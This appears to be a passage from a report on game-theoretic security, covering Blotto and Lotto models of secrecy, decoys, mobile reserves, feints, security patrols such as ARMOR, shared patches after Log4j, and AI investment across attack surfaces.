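Secrecy helps the defender under the winner-take-all rule, where an attacker who can see the defenses may win twice as much as one who can't. But only the final placement has to stay secret. Knowing the probabilities behind an optimal randomized defense doesn't help an attacker who can't see the resulting placement, because the defender chose those probabilities to limit the losses from any attack.

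When budgets bind only on average and each side tries to maximize the total value of the targets it wins, a defender with twice the attacker's budget keeps 75% of the value, whether the attacker knows nothing about its plan or knows all the probabilities. If the attacker sees the actual allocation, the defender keeps 50%. Disclosure can still be the better policy when attackers have to pay for their force, or when the defender is strong enough to put a valuable target out of reach.

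### What full visibility costs

Paarporn and Marden give the best allocation for a defender who must place resources in public before a General Lotto game. It should divide them in proportion to the value of the targets. If all its resources are public, it then keeps

1 − Y/X of the total value when X is more than Y, and nothing otherwise.

If the defender hides its allocation and its budget X is at least as large as the attacker's budget Y, it keeps a fraction 1 − Y/(2X) of the total value. If the attacker can see the allocation, the defender loses twice as much, so to keep 95% of the value it needs 20 times the attacker's budget instead of 10.

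An attacker that can see the defender's allocation gains because it no longer wastes force. Against a hidden allocation, it loses half of the contests it enters, along with the force it sent to them. When it can see the allocation, it sends just enough to win the targets it attacks and nothing to the others.

Suppose the defender has 16 units of force to protect the plant worth 10, the warehouse worth 5 and the office worth 1, and the attacker has 8 units. If the defender publicly allocates 10, 5 and 1, the attacker needs one unit of force per unit of value at every target, so it takes 8 of the 16 units of value on average. If the defender publicly puts a third of its force on each target, the attacker can take the plant with 5.3 units and use the rest to take the warehouse half the time, for an expected loss of 12.5. With hidden defenses instead of a public allocation, the expected loss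 would be 4.

Many defenders have some resources that everyone can see, such as walls, and others they can hide. Paarporn and Marden's formula also covers these mixtures. The table applies it to a defender with twice the attacker's budget.

| Share of the defender's budget that is hidden | Share of the value it keeps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 25% | 70% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 100% | 75% |

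By hiding a tenth of its budget, the defender recovers more than half of what it loses when its whole allocation is visible. An attacker who sees 9 units at a target can no longer be sure that slightly more than 9 will win, because the hidden force may be there too.

When the defender must hold every target, the effect of visibility depends on the type of budget. With average budgets, visibility again doubles the resources the defender needs, so a 95% chance of holding 100 targets takes 2,000 times the attacker's resources instead of 1,000. With hard budgets, an attacker who sees the allocation gets through if and only if the defender has less than 100 times the attacker's resources. Even perfect secrecy lowers this requirement only slightly for a defender who wants a 95% chance, to between 95 and 97.5 times the attacker's resources. It helps much more if the defender accepts an even chance,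 which takes between 50 and 75 times the attacker's resources.

Under the lottery rule, secrecy does not help the defender in the fixed-budget games described earlier. Each side uses a single fixed allocation, and the defender's is already the best one against an attacker who knows it.

### Partial sightings and the price of reconnaissance

An attacker may only sometimes find out what it faces. Brethouwer, van Ginkel and Lindelauf (2024), in *General Lotto Games with Scouts*, study a problem that the Dutch Ministry of Defence gave them, in which a drone may spot troops on their way to a battle. In their model of a single target, the attacker learns the defender's exact force with probability u before it commits its own. If the defender is the stronger side, the attacker wins with probability

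(Y/X + u)/2 when u is below Y/X

Y/X when u is Y/X or more.

An attacker that sees the defender's force at a target can match it and always win. This takes X units on average, so each unit adds 1/X to the attacker's chance of success. A unit sent without seeing the defender's force adds only half as much. Sightings therefore double the value of the attacker's units until it has none left to send.

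If the defender has twice the attacker's budget, its chance of holding the target falls from 75% to 50% as u rises from 0 to 0.5, and then stays there. If it has ten times the attacker's budget, its chance falls from 95% to 90% as u rises from 0 to 0.1. So a strong defender can lose the whole benefit of secrecy if a tenth of its placements leak, because a weak attacker can't exploit more sightings than that. Once u passes these thresholds, the defender has no reason to randomize, and Brethouwer and colleagues find that it should send the same force every time.

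A defender weaker than the attacker should do the opposite and gamble more, by defending less often but with larger forces. A defender with half the attacker's budget should defend half the time if the attacker never sees its force, and it then holds the target 25% of the time. If the attacker detects its force half the time, it should defend only a third of the time, and it holds the target 8% of the time.

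Even crude information about the defender's force helps an attacker. In *The Value of Compromising Strategic Intent in General Lotto Games*, Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden (2024) give one side a sensor that shows only whether the opponent's force is above a fixed threshold. By their formula, an attacker with half the defender's budget does best with a threshold equal to the defender's average force. This raises its chance of winning from 25% to 33%, a third of the gain from seeing everything.

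Reconnaissance also uses up resources that the attacker could use as force. Suppose the defender has 100 units on average, the attacker has 50, and detecting the defender's allocation with certainty would take 50 units. Brethouwer and colleagues assume that a one-third chance of detection takes a third as many units, though they note that in practice the last details usually take the most resources to learn. The attacker should then spend about 17 units on scouting and 33 on force, which raises its chance of winning from a quarter to a third. If certain detection takes more than 100 units, this attacker should not scout. A defender can therefore protect its secrecy by making scouting require more resources, without having to make it impossible.

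### Patrols whose odds the attacker can study

Security planners often assume that an attacker will watch a site for weeks before striking. A *Stackelberg security game* models this. The defender first commits to a probability of guarding each target. The attacker learns these probabilities and picks a target without knowing where the guards will be on the day. In the simplest version, a guard stops any attack on the target it covers.

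With k guards and n equally valuable targets, the defender does best by covering each target with probability k/n. For example, if 8 guards protect 10 targets and the defender chooses at random which two to leave open each day, a single attack fails 80% of the time. If the guards always stand at the same 8 targets, or the attacker can see where they are that morning, the attack always succeeds. To stop 95% of attacks, the defender needs guards for 95% of the targets, so the number of guards needed still grows in proportion to the number of targets.

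When targets differ in value, the defender evens out the attacker's expected gains, as in the previous section. In *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, Guo, An and colleagues give an example with two districts worth 12 each and a third worth 2. A police station with one patrol covers each of the valuable districts half the time, so its expected loss from an attack on either one is 6. With two patrols, it covers each valuable district with probability 7/8 and the third with probability 1/4, and its expected loss falls to 1.5 whichever district the attacker chooses.

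The police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a system based on this model in 2007. ARMOR, short for Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes, randomized the checkpoints on roads into the airport and the routes of dog patrols in the terminals. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes it as apparently the first use of game theory to make operational security recommendations. Terrorist attacks were too rare for anyone to tell whether it prevented any, but the police recorded a significant increase in seizures of firearms and drugs after introducing it, and kept using it for another ten years.

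The seizures are evidence that the patrols became better at catching ordinary offenders, who may not have studied the patrol probabilities. They don't show how well the system would work against a patient attacker, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of randomizing from the effects of other changes at the airport. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) acknowledges that evaluations of such systems could be quite limited. It reports that a later project, TRUSTS, ran the largest field evaluation of a security game up to then, and that defenders did better when the model allowed for adversaries who don't reason perfectly.

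Attackers may also know less than the model assumes, and *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) questions whether the Stackelberg model is always appropriate. The doubt matters little in practice if the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, because the same patrol probabilities are then optimal whether or not the attacker can study them.

### When openness is better

Visible defenses can steer an attacker toward targets whose loss does less harm, as in Powell's sequential model. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) note that much work on homeland security recommends disclosure. They explain that truthful disclosure is never worse than secrecy in a model where the attacker already knows everything relevant about the defender.

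This differs from the doubling of losses in the Blotto game because the contest rules are different. Under Blotto's winner-take-all rule, an attacker who sees 10 units at a target can win it by sending 11. In the homeland security models, more protection steadily lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, and the attacker can't cancel it by sending slightly more force. The best defense in those models is a fixed allocation, so the defender has no random draw to hide.

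Visible strength can also deter an attack altogether, but only if the attacker has some other use for its resources. An attacker with a fixed budget that it can't spend elsewhere gains nothing by holding back. The company with 20 essential functions, described earlier, faces an attacker who pays for its force. The company's spending and expected losses add up to 200 whether it randomizes or defends every function heavily enough to make attacks unprofitable. The second plan would not last if the defenses were hidden, because the company would be tempted to cut its spending once attackers stayed away. Displaying the defenses therefore lets the company spend more to prevent breaches without raising the total, and customers who would also suffer from a breach have reason to prefer that.

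A public commitment can help even against an attacker with a fixed budget. Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2021), in *Strategically revealing intentions in General Lotto games*, let one side publicly make a binding commitment of resources to some targets. For each of these targets, the opponent must either match the commitment and take the target or abandon the target. Both sides then use their remaining resources to play a General Lotto game for the other targets.

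If the two sides agree on the targets' values, the weaker side never gains by announcing its allocation. The stronger side can gain, but only by committing more than the opponent's entire budget to a valuable target. Suppose the defender has 2 units, the attacker has 1, and one target holds 60% of the total value. The defender announces that it is committing just over 1 unit to that target, and the two sides fight over the rest with about 1 unit each. The defender keeps 60% plus half of the remaining 40%, or 80%, compared with 75% if it announces nothing. With twice the attacker's budget, the defender gains by announcing only if the target holds more than half of the total value. With ten times the budget, the target only has to hold more than a tenth.

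This result holds only because the attacker can't save up units to exceed its budget when it responds to the commitment. An attacker that could strike with 2 units half the time would sometimes take the target.

The rule that a weaker side should keep its allocation secret has two known exceptions. The first arises when the two sides value the targets differently, which can produce several equilibria. Paarporn and colleagues show that either side can sometimes secure a payoff close to that of its best equilibrium by committing to claim a target that matters little to its opponent. The second arises when two players face a common adversary on separate fronts. In *When showing your hand pays off*, Chandan, Paarporn and Marden (2020) found cases where one of the two players benefits from announcing a commitment.

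Revealing the allocation may also influence the people who carry out an attack. In *Information Structure of Defection Decisions in a Colonel Blotto Model of Deterrence*, Mott, Grimsman and Paarporn (2026) consider two targets and attacking troops who desert if they think their risk of capture is too high. Each defender can capture one attacker, so 40 defenders can capture at most 40% of 100 attackers. If the troops know how both sides have divided their forces but not which target they will be sent to, each judges the risk by the average across both targets.

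Whether the defender should let attackers see their own target's defenses depends on how much risk the attackers accept. If they accept less than 40%, the defender should keep the defenses hidden, because otherwise some attackers who would have deserted will see that their target is lightly guarded. If they accept 40% or more, the average risk never deters them, but seeing a heavily guarded target might.

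### Hiding strength, showing it and setting decoys

A defender can also hide how many resources it has. In the example from Guo and colleagues, suppose the police station has one patrol on half of all days and two on the others. On a two-patrol day, it can put the second patrol in plain clothes. An attacker that sees one patrol then can't tell which kind of day it is, so it still strikes one of the two valuable districts. The station covers both districts on two-patrol days and loses nothing, compared with 1.5 if it reveals both patrols. Its loss on one-patrol days stays at 6.

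This works even if the attacker knows that the police use plain clothes. Guo and colleagues prove that hiding resources this way is never worse than public commitment when the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. Otherwise, public commitment can be better. For example, if the police value an arrest in the third district at 8, they do better to publish the patrol probabilities and draw the attacker there. They then expect to gain 0.5 on two-patrol days, compared with 0 if they hide the second patrol.

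If attackers have to buy their force, a defender may prefer to show its strength. Paarporn and Brown (2022), in *Strategically revealing capabilities in General Lotto games*, study a defender whose budget is either high or low, and an attacker who doesn't know which. The defender always signals "strong" when it is strong, and sometimes when it is weak. The attacker knows how often a weak defender does this.

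For example, suppose the targets are worth 100 in total, each attacking unit costs 1, and the defender is equally likely to have 60 units or 25. An attacker who knows the defender's budget doesn't attack if that budget is at least 50, because each attacking unit then wins at most 100/(2 × 50) = 1. The table shows the defender's results under three policies.

| Defender's policy | Chance that the attacker stays out | Share of the value the defender keeps |
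|---|---|---|
| Reveal nothing | 0% | 46% |
| Always tell the truth | 50% | 68% |
| Bluff 40% of the time when weak | 70% | 81% |

With the third policy, a defender who signals strength has 50 units on average, just enough to keep the attacker out. More frequent bluffing would lower this average, and the attacker would start to ignore the signal. Paarporn and Brown find that in some cases the best policy nearly doubles the defender's payoff. But the defender must be able to commit to the chosen rate of bluffing. A weak defender who could bluff freely would always do so, and the attacker would then learn nothing from the signal.

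Decoys hide which targets are real. If there are as many decoys as real targets and the attacker can't tell them apart, it wastes half its force on decoys. Under the winner-take-all rule with average budgets, this helps the defender as much as doubling its own budget. A defender with twice the attacker's budget keeps 87.5% of the value instead of 75%. For a 95% chance of holding all of 100 targets, it needs 500 times the attacker's budget instead of 1,000 times. Decoys are therefore worth buying if they cost less than the defender's existing force and stay convincing under inspection.

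### Does the defense survive a leak?

*A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) reports that some security professionals distrust "security through obscurity", meaning protection that depends only on the attacker's ignorance. This objection is strong against a fixed defense that the defender hopes to keep hidden, but much weaker against a randomized one.

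If the general at the two mountain passes secretly keeps the same arrangement every day, the attacker wins every time after learning it. If the general instead tosses a coin each day to choose the arrangement, the defense still holds half the time, even against an attacker who has read the orders describing the coin toss. A spy who learns the result of one day's toss can exploit it only on that day.

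The difference grows with time. If an arrangement has a 2% chance of leaking each week, a fixed one has about a 65% chance of leaking within a year, but a defender who draws a new arrangement every week faces an informed attacker in one week out of fifty on average. Zhuang and colleagues point out that attackers often probe a computer system many times before they succeed, which makes a fixed arrangement harder to hide.

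Decoys and plainclothes patrols fall between these two cases. They still work when the attacker knows that the defender uses them, but an attacker who learns which servers are fake can ignore them until the defender replaces them. Attackers will eventually learn about walls and other defenses that can't be rearranged, so the defender should plan these as if they were public. Under the winner-take-all rule, that means allocating them in proportion to the targets' values. The defender should rely on secrecy only for the guards and sensors it can move.

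## Can a fast-moving reserve replace a guard on every target?

A mobile reserve can replace most of the guards if it reaches an attacked target before the target falls. In a simple example with 100 targets, the defender then needs 3 times the attacker's force. If the reserve arrives too late, the defender needs 100 times the attacker's force to be certain of holding every target, the same as when the defender can't move any forces after the fight begins.

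### Arriving in time

Suppose, only as an illustration, that a defender must hold n targets against an attacker with Y units, under the winner-take-all rule with ties going to the defender. Each target has a local guard of h units, which delays a large attack but can't stop it. The rest of the defender's force is a reserve that can go to any target. The time it takes to arrive is the time needed to detect the attack plus the travel time.

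If this response time is no longer than the delay, a single reserve of Y units protects every target, because it can match the attacker's whole force wherever the attack comes. The defender's total need is then

nh + Y.

With n = 100 and h = 0.02Y, the defender needs 2Y for the local guards and Y for the reserve, or 3Y in total. Without a reserve, the defender would need 100Y for guards strong enough to stop the attack.

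Suppose the local guard can hold out for 10 minutes, detection takes 3 and travel takes 5. The reserve arrives with two minutes to spare. If detection takes 6 minutes, the reserve arrives a minute after the target has fallen. A larger reserve would not help, so a defender that can't respond faster or delay the attacker longer has to put Y units on every target. When response times vary, the probability of holding a target can't exceed the probability that the reserve arrives in time. If the reserve is late for one large attack in ten, the defender has at most a 90% chance of stopping the next one, regardless of the reserve's size.

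The force a defender needs still grows linearly with the number of targets, but each new target adds only h. A defender with 1,000 targets needs 21Y instead of 1,000Y, and 20Y of that goes to the local guards.

Targets that are far apart may need several reserves. If the defender divides the 100 targets into five regions and keeps a reserve of Y in each, it needs 7Y in total. In the extreme case, every target needs its own reserve, which is the same as a full guard on every target.

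The Roman emperor Constantine had too few reserve armies to reach every region quickly. Klostermeyer and Mynhardt (2014) recount in *Protecting a Graph with Mobile Guards* that Rome had once been strong enough to secure every region with troops stationed there, but by the fourth century it had four mobile field armies for eight regions. An army could move to help a neighboring region only if another army was in the same place to help launch it. Constantine placed two armies in Rome and two in Constantinople, which put every region within one move except Britain, which took at least four moves to secure.

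### When both sides have to travel

In the timing model, an attack can appear anywhere without warning, but an attacker that has to travel gives the defender a chance to respond before it strikes. Shishika, Guan and colleagues study this case in *Dynamic Defender-Attacker Blotto Game* (2021). Their game takes place on a graph, a set of locations (nodes) joined by routes (edges), and each unit can move along one edge per step. The defender sees where the attacker's units are and moves first. The attacker sees the new defense and then moves. The attacker wins as soon as it has more units than the defender at any node.

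This order of play favors the attacker. If both sides moved at the same time, the defender could gain by randomizing, so the results describe the defender's worst case.

Guan, Shishika and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Adversarial Resource Allocation*, define the *critical resource ratio* as the smallest ratio of the defender's budget to the attacker's that guarantees a successful defense. The defender chooses its starting positions after seeing the attacker's. The ratio is at least the largest number of targets the attacker can reach in one step from any single node, including the node itself if units can wait there. The attacker moves last, so the defender must already have Y units, the size of the attacker's whole force, at each of those targets.

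On a one-way ring where units can wait, the defender needs 2Y units, however many targets the ring has. It keeps Y units at the attacker's node and Y at the next one, and moves both groups forward whenever the attacker advances. By the same reasoning, the defender needs 3Y units on a two-way ring and 5Y on a square grid, where it covers the attacker's node and its four neighbors.

The defender needs 100Y to protect a hub joined to 99 outer targets, because an attacker at the hub can reach any outer target in one step. This layout was one of the easiest to protect when the defender only had to keep the surviving nodes connected. The defender also needs nY for n targets if the attacker can go directly from any target to any other, as an attacker on the internet often can.

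Meeting the lower limit isn't always enough. Shishika and colleagues give an example with five nodes, where the attacker can reach at most three in one step and the defender has 3Y. The attacker moves its whole force to node 1 and then to node 2. To stay safe, the defender has to rearrange its units in one step, but one of them needs two. On this graph, the same plan works whenever the defender has less than 4Y.

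Guan and colleagues therefore work backward. They first find all allocations that are safe for one step. They then keep only those from which the defender can reach another safe allocation whatever the attacker does next, and repeat this until no more allocations are removed. The smallest total force among the remaining allocations gives the critical resource ratio.

Changing one edge can greatly change the ratio. On a one-way ring of five nodes where units can't wait, the ratio is 1, since the defender always knows where the attacker will go. Making one edge two-way raises it to 5. If a neighboring edge is also made two-way, the ratio falls to 4. If units are instead allowed to wait at one node, it falls to 3. Extra routes can help the defender because its own units can use them too.

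The starting positions also matter. In another example from Shishika and colleagues, the defender has seven units for seven nodes and the attacker has one. The defender could put a unit on every node and never lose, but if it starts with four units on one node, the attacker can win in two steps.

Guan and colleagues also tested their strategies with small robots. On a map with seven locations, five of which needed protection, the calculated ratio of defenders to attackers was 4. Eight defending robots held off two attackers, but the attackers broke through when the researchers removed one defender.

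*HGFormer* (2025) addresses a related game in which both sides transfer resources between nodes before each round of contests. It uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to choose the initial allocation and the later transfers. This kind of training can find good plans for large networks, but it doesn't provide a ratio that guarantees a defense.

### Early warning

So far the defender has always known where the attacker is. In *Path Defense in Dynamic Defender-Attacker Blotto Games (dDAB) with Limited Information*, Chen, Ferguson and colleagues (2022) study a defender that sees attacking units only when they come within k steps of a path it must protect. The path is a shortest route between two places, so an attacker one step off it can threaten at most three consecutive targets on the path at once, because a node next to targets further apart would create a shorter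 route.

The defender divides the path into sections of 2k + 3 targets and gives each section a group of three units for every attacking unit. The group waits in the middle of its section and has enough time to reach either end when an attacker comes into view. Chen and colleagues prove that no defense with fewer units works on every possible network. The table applies their formula to a path of 100 targets.

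| Steps of warning | Force the defender needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100Y |
| 1 | 60Y |
| 5 | 24Y |
| 10 | 15Y |
| 20 | 9Y |
| 49 or more | 3Y |

The first few steps of warning save the most. Seeing five steps out instead of none saves 76Y, while extending the view from 20 steps to 49 saves only 6Y. The defender can therefore compare the cost of sensors with the cost of the force they replace.

### Responding after the attack begins

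In the game on a graph, a target falls as soon as the attacker outnumbers the defender there. The results are very different if each target can hold out for one step while help arrives. Klostermeyer and Mynhardt survey such games, in which the attacker strikes an unguarded target and a guard moves there from a neighboring target.

One guard of strength Y can protect any number of targets if every target is one step from every other and can hold out for one step while the guard arrives. If the defender has to move before the attacker, the same layout needs a full guard on each of the n targets, or nY in total. The single guard is enough only if attacks come one at a time and the guard can stay at the last target it defended.

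On a two-way ring of 100 targets, the defender needs 50 guards if it cannot watch the attacker approach, because an attack may come anywhere and each guard can cover only two neighboring targets. With a view of the approach, it needs only 3Y guards.

The defender also has to refill its reserve. With a hub and 99 outer targets, the defender needs 99 guards if only one can move after each attack, but only two if all of them can move. The guard at the hub goes to the attacked target, and the other moves to the hub to prepare for the next attack.

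### Simultaneous attacks and feints

Striking several targets at once doesn't help an attacker if the defender can see the size of each attack and divide its reserve to match. The attacking forces still add up to Y, so a reserve of Y is enough. Guan and colleagues prove a similar result for the game on a graph. If the attacker sends 70% of its force one way and 30% another, the defender divides its own force in the same proportions and plays two separate games.

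Local guards also limit how many targets the attacker can threaten at once. In the example with 100 targets, each guard can stop an attack of up to 0.02Y, so the attacker can threaten at most 49.

A reserve that can't divide is easier to overwhelm. If every attack requires a whole response team, however small the attack, ten simultaneous attacks require ten teams. *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets* (De Nittis and Gatti, 2018) studies a single mobile responder against an attacker with several units. An alarm shows which target is under attack, and each attack takes a set time to succeed. The attacker can watch the responder and strike all at once or in sequence. The paper illustrates the problem with three of the November 2015 attacks in Paris, which took place within about 1,150 meters of one another.

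Misjudging the number of attackers by one, in either direction, can make the responder's result worse by an arbitrarily large factor. Suppose two distant targets are worth 1 and 1,000. A responder that expects a single attacker goes to the minor target when its alarm sounds. A second attacker then takes the major target, so the responder saves 1 instead of 1,000. De Nittis and Gatti find that when a responder has no idea how many attackers there are, randomizing its response can give it a guarantee twice as good as any fixed rule could.

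Feints create a similar problem for a reserve that can divide, if the defender can't tell them from the main attack in time. Suppose each convincing feint uses f units. An attacker that sets off k alarms has Y − (k − 1)f units left for the main attack, and the defender must send that many to each of the k targets to be certain of stopping it. The table shows the number of alarms for which the defender needs the largest reserve in the example with 100 targets.

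| Force needed for each feint | Alarms | Reserve needed | Total with local guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| feints impossible | 1 | Y | 3Y |
| 0.1Y | 5 or 6 | 3Y | 5Y |
| 0.02Y | 25 or 26 | 13Y | 15Y |
| 0.002Y | 100 | 80Y | 82Y |
| none | 100 | 100Y | 102Y |

If feints take no force, a reserve is slightly worse than a full guard on every target. A defender that can't cover every alarm can choose among them at random. If it covers half, it stops the main attack half the time. It can also wait for the local guards to report how large each attack is, but the wait counts as part of the detection time.

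An attacker can also draw the reserve to one side with a feint, then strike on the other. The reserve must then travel from the first target instead of its base. If the base is in the middle, this can double the trip, from 5 minutes to 10 in the earlier example, and the reserve arrives too late. Keeping a second reserve of Y at the base during the first attack prevents this delay but raises the total from 3Y to 4Y. If the defender can see the size of the feint, it doesn't need the second reserve, because it can send only enough to match the feint and keep the rest at the base.

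### Attacks on alarms, communications and the reserve

*Multi-resource defensive strategies for patrolling games with alarm systems* (2016) explains that when an alarm is perfectly reliable, responders do best to wait at well-chosen places instead of patrolling. An attacker that can watch a patrol will strike when the patrol is in the worst position to respond. If responders stay in the best position, the attacker gains nothing by timing the attack.

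*Adversarial patrolling with spatially uncertain alarm signals* (2015) proves that waiting for an alarm can remain the best plan even if the alarm misses half of all attacks, though only for some layouts. False alarms are harder to handle, and the responder may do best to ignore some alarms at random. An attacker that can trigger false alarms therefore gets the benefits of a feint without committing any force.

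Cutting the defender's communications slows the reserve's response. In the earlier example, the reserve had two minutes to spare, so a two-minute interruption does no harm. A three-minute interruption makes the reserve late and raises the force needed from 3Y to 100Y. The defender can prepare for this interruption by strengthening the local guards. If the delay they cause is proportional to their size, raising each guard from 0.02Y to 0.03Y extends the delay from 10 minutes to 15 and brings the total to only 4Y. The defender can also let the reserve act on an alarm without waiting for orders.

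The reserve is an attractive target, since all 100 targets depend on it. A reserve of Y troops can defend its own base because it matches the attacker's whole force, but a repair crew or a store of spare parts needs a guard of another Y, which also brings the total to 4Y. Guarding the base doesn't protect the reserve's route. If one bridge leads to half the targets, the attacker can delay the reserve without fighting it by destroying the bridge.

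### Faster attackers

A fast attacker can force the defense to use almost as many guards as there are targets. Otte and Groß (2026), in *Multi-Defender Single-Attacker Perimeter Defense Game on a Cylinder*, study a single attacker trying to cross a closed perimeter. Each defender can move along the perimeter and blocks one stretch of it at a time. The attacker starts next to a guarded stretch and moves faster than the defenders, and all the players can see one another.

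As the attacker runs along the perimeter, the nearest defender runs beside it and slowly falls behind. The other defenders come around from the opposite direction, and one of them must meet the attacker before it gets past the first. If the attacker is s times as fast as the defenders, m defenders can hold a perimeter of up to

m + (m − 1) × 2/(s − 1) stretches.

The table gives the number of defenders needed for 100 stretches.

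| Attacker's speed relative to the defenders | Defenders needed |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 6 |
| 1.5 times | 21 |
| 2 times | 34 |
| 3 times | 51 |
| 11 times | 84 |
| 101 times | 99 |

One defender is enough if it is faster than the attacker, because it can follow the attacker. If the attacker is even slightly faster, the defense needs six defenders, and if the attacker is twice as fast, they must guard a third of the perimeter at any moment.

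### Which resources can move in time

Some resources can reach any target within seconds. A defender can give more computing time to an overloaded service, block a hostile address across a whole network, or assign an analyst to a new alert. Other resources take much longer to produce. Engineers must write and test a software patch, a factory must build a replacement transformer, and new staff need training. A defender that starts acquiring these after an attack begins will usually be too late, so it should count them in its reserve only if they already exist.

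How fast the reserve must be depends on how long the system can do without the target. Suppose a power company has 100 substations and can manage without any one of them for two weeks. If it can deliver and install a spare transformer within that time, a few shared spares can protect all 100 substations against a few losses at once. But a substation that supplies a hospital with only a day's backup power needs a spare on site.

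Fast-moving resources can protect a target until slower ones arrive. For example, a network block can isolate a vulnerable server within seconds and keep it safe until a patch is ready. But the isolated server may also be unavailable to its users. If every service must keep running, the defender loses by blocking one, just as it would if an attack succeeded.

An analyst's attention can shift quickly between targets but is easily overloaded. If each alert takes six minutes to check, ten that arrive together take an hour. If each target can hold out for 30 minutes, the analyst can deal with only the first five in time. An attacker that can easily generate alerts can therefore delay even a fast reserve, and the defender may gain more from dismissing false alerts faster than from adding forces to answer real ones.

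## What if one defense or one exploit reaches many targets at once?

If one defense protects every target, the advantage the defender needs can stop growing with the number of targets. If one exploit works on every target, keeping most of the value can be as hard as holding every target. Standard Blotto games leave out both possibilities because they assume that force at one target has no effect at any other. Paarporn and Marden call this assumption inadequate for networked systems, where one failure can lead to others.

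### Force that counts at every target

Suppose each unit of defense counts in full at all n targets, as when every server blocks the same list of hostile addresses. The defender then has X units at each target instead of X/n. Likewise, if one exploit works on every machine, the attacker's Y units count in full at every target. The table shows the budget ratios a defender of 100 targets needs under the winner-take-all rule with average budgets.

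| Defense | Attack | Ratio to keep 95% of the value | Ratio for a 95% chance of holding every target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Separate | 10 | 1,000 |
| Separate | Shared | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Shared | Separate | 0.1 | 10 |
| Shared | Shared | 10 | 10 |

A shared attack brings Y units to each target, while a defender with separate defenses has only X/n at each on average. The defender therefore keeps a fraction 1 − nY/(2X) of the value, which is also its chance of holding every target. When the defender must hold them all, a shared exploit gives the attacker no extra advantage, because a single breach is already enough to win.

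If both sides share their force, the defender needs a ratio of 10 to keep 95% of the value, the same as when neither side shares. But it now loses all 100 targets 5% of the time and otherwise loses none.

These figures assume that a unit of shared force costs the same as a unit at a single target. *Special Versus General Protection and Attack of Two Assets* (Hausken, 2019) lets the costs differ. Each side can buy special effort, which counts at one asset, or general effort, which counts at both. At a bank, for example, gas masks protect only the people, while trained guards can protect people, cash and computers. General effort is not worth buying if a unit costs as much as two special units, one for each asset. If a general unit costs no more than the cheaper special unit, neither side needs special effort.

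Hausken uses the lottery rule to compare the cases where only one side's effort can apply to every asset at once. With two equally valuable assets and equal unit costs for the two sides, each asset falls half the time when both sides use special effort or both use general effort. Each falls a third of the time if only the defender's effort is general, and two thirds of the time if only the attacker's is. With 100 assets, these last two chances become about 1% and 99%.

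### The work left at each target

A software patch is only partly a shared defense. Programmers write it once, but someone has to test and install it on each machine. If writing it takes F hours and each machine takes c hours, the total is

F + nc.

The shared work, F, is more than the total work at the machines, c for each one, when there are fewer than F/c machines, and less when there are more. For example, if a patch takes 1,000 hours to write and half an hour per machine to test and install, the two are equal at 2,000 machines.

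| Machines | Hours to write | Hours to test and install | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,005 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 51,000 |

Above 2,000 machines, the total becomes nearly proportional to n again. Sharing a fix still saves a great deal of work, because writing a separate one for each of 100,000 machines would take about 100 million hours. But at this scale, only faster installation can reduce the total much further.

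Missed machines also matter if one breach is enough for the attacker. If each machine independently has a 99% chance of getting the patch, the chance that all of them get it is 37% for 100 machines and close to zero for 1,000. For a 95% chance of covering all 1,000, each machine needs a 99.995% chance of getting the patch.

Log4j shows how much work one flaw can create at each target. It is a free logging component that programmers had built into thousands of software packages. In December 2021, a flaw in it became public. The flaw was easy to exploit and could give an attacker broad control of a system. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an official US inquiry, found that one federal cabinet department had spent 33,000 hours, or more than 16 years of one person's work, protecting its own networks.

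Much of the difficulty was in finding the component, because there was no list of the products that contained it. Installing the upgrade could also disrupt operations, so each organization had to weigh that risk against the risk of waiting. The board found that the organizations that responded best already knew where they used Log4j. The board also expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

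Yet attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts predicted, and by July 2022 the board knew of no significant Log4j-based attack on critical infrastructure. But it warned that nobody had authoritative figures on exploitation. A flaw shared by many targets makes a mass attack possible, but attackers still have to find the vulnerable systems and have a reason to attack them.

### Sharing warnings between targets

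An alarm at one target may also help a defender recognize the same attack at another. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, studies this in a model where an attacker and a defender invest in AI tools and compete over N attack surfaces, the points where an attacker might get in.

Bono's *arms race ratio* compares how much one more unit of investment by each side changes the probability of a breach. If the ratio is below 1, an extra unit of defense reduces that probability by more than an extra unit of attack raises it. For a single surface, before either side has invested in AI, the ratio is

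R0 = α/(δ0·s).

Here α is the rate at which AI investment initially strengthens the attack, δ0 is the effectiveness of defensive AI before the attacker's AI has eroded it, and s is the defender's capacity to process signals such as alerts and logs.

With N surfaces, the defender has to divide this capacity, so each surface gets s/N^ρ. The exponent ρ (rho) determines how quickly each surface's share shrinks as N grows. If a fixed team of analysts has to watch everything, ρ is close to 1 and each surface gets about 1/N of their attention. If automated systems can handle more surfaces with few extra resources, ρ is close to 0.

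Sharing restores some of what each surface loses. The symbol γ (gamma) is the fraction of a signal's usefulness that carries over from one surface to another, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. Each surface has its own signals plus a fraction γ of those from the other N − 1, which makes its effective capacity (s/N^ρ) × (1 + γ(N − 1)). Putting this in place of s gives

R0 = αN^ρ/[δ0·s·(1 + γ(N − 1))].

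Suppose α/(δ0·s) = 0.2, so the defender has a strong position on a single surface, and ρ = 1. With 100 surfaces and no sharing, R0 is 0.2 × 100 = 20. At γ = 0.1, the sharing term is 1 + 0.1 × 99 = 10.9, and R0 falls to 20/10.9, or about 1.8. At γ = 1, it returns to 0.2.

| γ | 10 surfaces | 100 surfaces | 1,000 surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 20 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.8 | 1.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.996 |
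| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

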